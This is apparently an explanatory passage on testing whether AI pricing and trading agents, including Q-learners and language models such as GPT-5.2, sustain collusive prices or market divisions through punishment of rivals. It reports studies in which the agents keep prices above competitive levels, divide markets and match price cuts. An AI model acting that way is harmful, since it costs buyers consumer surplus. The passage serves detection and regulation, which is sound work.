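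Another check is to rescale the market so that every price and cost is ten times higher. Competitive and collusive prices should then both be ten times higher. Some trained agents instead kept adding 0.50 to their cost, although the competitive markup had risen from 0.47 to 4.73. They had looked competitive at the original scale only because their fixed markup happened to be close to the competitive one.

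Finally, the researchers test agents they know will punish, to check that the method detects them. A model told to answer any price cut with one period at the competitive price responded by 1.72 per unit, and the cut lost money.

The method worked less well in a second game, where agents who privately know an asset's value decide how much to trade. Heavy trading moves the price against them, so together they earn more if each trades less. The test detected agents told to punish heavy trading when they could see each other's orders, but not when they saw only the total of everyone's orders. A negative result therefore means little if the agents can't tell who deviated.

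### Equal profits, with and without punishment

In the pricing game, Q-learning programs answered a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the firm that had cut first lost money. In the trading game, Q-learners traded almost as little as a cartel would and earned just under half of a cartel's extra profit, but when one deviated, its rivals never responded. Random noise had made heavy trading look bad during training, so the programs had stopped trying it.

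Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models against different rivals. One rival always copied the agent's last price. Another cheated, cutting the monopoly price by 10–25% in about half of all periods. The researchers then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. This table shows the first training run of each type, with the gain from a cut added up over nine periods and measured against one period's competitive profit:

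| Training partner | Price | Profit relative to competition | Response per unit of a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| A rival that copies its last price | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A rival that often cheats | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Agents trained against the copying rival charged the same high price as agents trained against the cheating rival, and earned almost the same profit. But the first group didn't punish price cuts at all. They had learned that cutting the price was unprofitable, which was no longer true once they faced each other. The second group matched every cut, which gave their high price some protection.

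That protection was unreliable. In nine training runs against the cheating rival, seven pairs settled at 2.00 and matched a 10% cut in full, but the cut lost money in only four of those seven, and in two of the four the loss was small. Small cuts were profitable even when the rival matched them. A 5% cut from 2.00 leads to 1.90, which is close to the monopoly price of 1.93, so neither firm loses much profit.

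The agents learned to match price cuts because matching won back some sales, not because it deterred rivals. The cheating rival returned to the monopoly price after each cut whether or not the agent responded. An agent can therefore enforce high prices as a side effect of training for something else.

When Tran and Yu put one agent of each type in the same market, the test showed which one was enforcing the price. The agent from the cheating rival matched a price cut, making it unprofitable, while the other ignored a cut, leaving it profitable. An investigator should therefore force each agent to deviate in turn.

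Language models given only written instructions rarely punished an agent for breaking the pattern. Of the nine models in the pricing game, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did, matching a 10% price cut in full. It reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Other models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated.

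Even GPT-5.2's written plan did not fully predict what it would do. Tran and Yu gave it the same history and the same plan to match price cuts, but told it that only current profit counted. It then lowered its price by 0.40 for each unit of its rival's cut, about as much as a firm that wasn't trying to punish the rival would.

The study covered pricing and trading, not divisions of products or territories. The trained models were also small, and the study included no frontier models from companies other than OpenAI. It therefore does not show whether a threat sustained the divisions that Lin and colleagues observed.

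### Does a price war prove a threat?

The Q-learners' response is less clear evidence of a threat than it seems. When Tran and Yu forced one of the programs to *raise* its price, the rival again cut its own, by 1.26 per unit of the rise, even though punishing a price increase does nothing to deter undercutting.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) tested this with 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same pricing game. The researchers trained each pair and then switched off learning. In about nine out of ten pairs, every combination of starting prices led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. A return to high prices after a forced cut therefore doesn't show that the rival recognised cheating, because most pairs would have returned after any disturbance.

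They also asked whether cutting the price would be profitable. A single cut, after which the agent returned to its usual behaviour, lost money in 92% of pairs because of the rival's response. But an agent with full information about its rival's responses could have earned 17.5% more on average by planning all its later prices around them. The agents never found such plans because they had stopped experimenting.

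Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a punishing strategy can legitimately respond to any departure from the usual prices. Tran and Yu also count a response as enforcement whatever rule produces it, as long as the deviating agent doesn't profit from its price cut. But they tested only one-period deviations. An investigator should force longer ones too, because a rival may tolerate a single low price or be unable to stop sustained price cuts.

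### Forcing an agent into the other's market

The same method could test a division of products. In the example with costs of 40 and 50, suppose one agent sells only product A and its rival sells only product B, each at 70. A test could go as follows:

1. Let the agents settle into the division, then copy the market with their histories, notes and random numbers.
2. In one copy, force the first agent to sell 20 units of B for one round, while it continues to sell 60 units of A. In another copy, force it to do so for five rounds.
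3. Let both agents choose freely again, and record their output and profits in both products.
4. Compare each copy with the undisturbed market, and repeat the test with agents from separate runs.

Forcing entry for several rounds matters because the rival can't respond until the round after the agent enters. If the agent has already left by then, the rival has no entrant to fight in its own market.

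The analyst also needs to know how a rival with no interest in punishment would respond to the newcomer. In a market for B where firms choose quantities, it would cut its output from 60 units to 50. Selling more than 60 would be a sign of retaliation. To leave the newcomer with no profit, the rival would have to sell 80 units, and it would earn 800 from B instead of the 1,250 it would earn by selling 50.

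The rival might also respond by selling product A, which is harder to interpret because it could have earned 200 a round by selling 20 units of A all along. It may be punishing the entrant, or the entry may have shown it an opportunity it had missed. Researchers could test this by telling the rival's agent in another copy, where nobody has entered its market, what it would earn from A. If it starts selling A there too, profit alone could explain the response. Selling 40 units of A would be much stronger evidence of punishment, because the rival would earn nothing from them while reducing the entrant's profit on A from 1,800 to 600.

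| Does entry pay overall? | What the rival does | What happens next | Likely reason for the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, even if the rival doesn't punish it | Responds as its current profit requires | The entrant leaves | Entry is unprofitable |
| No, because of the rival's response | Sells more of the entrant's product than its current profit justifies | Both withdraw and the old split returns | Threat of retaliation in the entrant's market |
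| No, because of the rival's response | Sells more of its own product than its current profit justifies | The entrant leaves and the old split returns | Threat of a fight in the rival's market |
| Yes | Doesn't punish entry | The entrant keeps selling | The agent had not noticed the opportunity |
| Yes | Doesn't punish entry | The entrant leaves | Habit, instructions, a learning error, or fear of retaliation that would not have come |

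The return of the old split is weak evidence by itself. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso replaced the learned tables with random numbers, prices still returned to their earlier level in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs. A return can also take time. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), agents punished a price cut for one period and then gradually raised their prices, each matching the other. An analyst who stopped watching too early could mistake the temporarily low prices for lasting competition.

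A single profitable round may also be too little for an agent to learn from. Xu and colleagues' programs, whose earnings from one group of customers raised their estimates for others, would usually go back to conceding a group after one successful sale to it. They would then fall in the last row of the table, even though more practice might have changed their behaviour.

The placebos and controls would need to change as well. Agents that care only about the current round could serve as the placebo, because if they also divide the products, a threat of retaliation can't be the reason. An agent told to retaliate against entry would show whether the test can detect retaliation. The researchers should also vary the instructions. When Tran and Yu added a reference price to the prompt, most of their trained agents opened at exactly that price. Lin and colleagues had told their agents that producing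 none of a product could be justified, so a good first step would be to delete that advice and see whether the agents still divide the market.

The test should start from several situations. Tran and Yu taught some agents to respond to cheating with a price war by forcing such wars into their training. In three of four runs, the agents did so mainly in situations like those where they had learned it, such as early in a session. An agent might likewise defend its product against an entrant in the tenth round but ignore one in the fortieth.

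All of this requires a market that researchers can copy. For an agent that a firm already uses, Tran and Yu suggest testing it in a replica of its market or comparing deviations across similar real markets. A replica needs a realistic model of how buyers would respond to entry. If that model is wrong, entry that looks profitable in the test might lose money in practice.

### Changing the costs or the rival

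Another approach is to make the conceded market more attractive without forcing the agent to enter it. Suppose the analyst raises the rival's cost of making B and lets it set its most profitable price, while the idle agent's own cost of making B stays at 50. The agent compares the gain from entering for one round with what it loses in later rounds if the two firms then compete in both products:

| Rival's unit cost | Rival's price | One-time gain from entering | Change in profit in each later round | Weight on the next round's profit needed to stay out |
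|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 200 | −356 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 75 | 313 | −156 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 80 | 450 | +89 | No weight is high enough |

A patient agent that expects entry to bring back ordinary competition should stay out of the rival's product when the rival's cost is 40 or 50, but enter when it is 60. At 60, the agent earns more by competing in both products than it did from the division. If it still stays out, the prospect of ordinary competition can't be the reason. It may be following a habit or an instruction, or it may expect a harsher response, such as the rival selling at a loss.

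The same probe can check an innocent explanation, that the agent doesn't sell B because its costs are too high. If making B costs the agent 75, it should start selling when the price reaches 80. The analyst has to make sure the agent can see the new price, as Lin and colleagues' agents could.

Another test replaces one of the agents with a newcomer. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with trained Q-learning programs whose learning they had switched off. On a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price, the original pairs averaged 0.67. Programs from different pairs averaged only 0.13 when matched with each other, although all had trained in the same way, so the high prices had depended on the particular pair.

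*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) reports a similar breakdown when trained programs met new rivals, but also that collusion returned once the programs resumed learning. The test should therefore be run both with learning off, to show how the agent already behaves, and with learning on, to show whether the division would re-form.

Agents may do worse against any stranger, so a drop in prices after a swap doesn't prove that two agents had a special understanding. Arslan and colleagues compared programs that had always had the same partner with programs that had regularly changed partners. When they met a stranger, the first group lost 0.28 on a profit scale from 0 (the competitive level) to 1 (the monopoly level), and the second group lost 0.18. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

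For a division of products, the newcomer could be a program like the one Deshpande and Jacobson tested, which would enter the remaining agent's market if that were profitable. The analyst could see whether the remaining agent defends its own product and whether it takes up the one it had conceded. A language-model agent should face the newcomer both with and without its old notes, since its habit of staying out of the other market may come from them.

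### Does collusion require enforcement?

Tran and Yu say that collusion requires enforcement, so high prices that nobody enforces are not collusion. Many economists share this view. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes Harrington's definition, under which colluding firms use strategies that reward restraint and punish departures from it. It also quotes Abada and colleagues, who object that "harm to consumers comes from supra-competitive prices", whatever produces them.

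The two pairs of trained agents that charged 2.00 illustrate the disagreement. Given the demand in that game, buyers lose about 60% of their consumer surplus when the price rises from the competitive level to 2.00, whether the agents would punish a price cut or ignore it.

Asking about enforcement helps in choosing a remedy. Suppose a regulator orders both firms to let their agents try a 10% price cut from time to time. The agents trained against the copying rival would find the cut profitable and might learn to compete. In the four runs where agents from the cheating rival made such a cut unprofitable, the same order could teach them to keep prices where they are. Hiding the rival's prices might work better there, because an agent can't match a cut it doesn't see.

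A regulator can also use evidence of enforcement to predict what will happen to a new competitor. A division that rests on habit may disappear when a third firm enters, whereas agents that defend their territory may drive the newcomer out. A firm whose program punishes rivals for competing is arguably more to blame than one whose program missed an opportunity, although American and European law usually require an agreement or contact in either case.

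But a regulator that looked only for punishment would miss a lot of harm. Arslan and colleagues hid rivals' prices from some of their agents, and where those agents also couldn't send messages, they had no way to punish each other. Agents that kept the same partner still charged 1.66 on average, compared with 1.58 for agents that changed partners. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Q-learning programs can keep prices up indefinitely without any punishment.

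*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) finds that high prices can arise without threats among broad families of reasonable algorithms, which suggests that these results are not limited to badly designed programs that firms would soon replace. A ban that covered only programs that punish rivals would be easy to avoid, since a firm could hide its rival's prices from its agent and still charge more than the competitive price.

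Tran and Yu's definition therefore helps explain a high price and decide what to do about it, but it is a poor test of whether buyers have been harmed. For cases without costly punishment, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) suggests a broader warning sign, which is that firms don't lower prices despite an obvious short-term gain from doing so. The equivalent in a divided market is an agent that stays out of a segment even though entering would be immediately profitable. This sign would detect divisions that rest on threats, habits or learning errors.

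Such a test would not measure the harm, which depends on what buyers would pay if the agent did enter. The analyst can also use the copied market to estimate that harm, by keeping both agents selling both products until their quantities settle and then subtracting consumer surplus in the original market from consumer surplus in the copy. With costs of 40 and 50, the difference would be 444 per product if the agents settled into ordinary quantity competition. If they instead managed to restrain output in both products, buyers might gain little from the end of the division.
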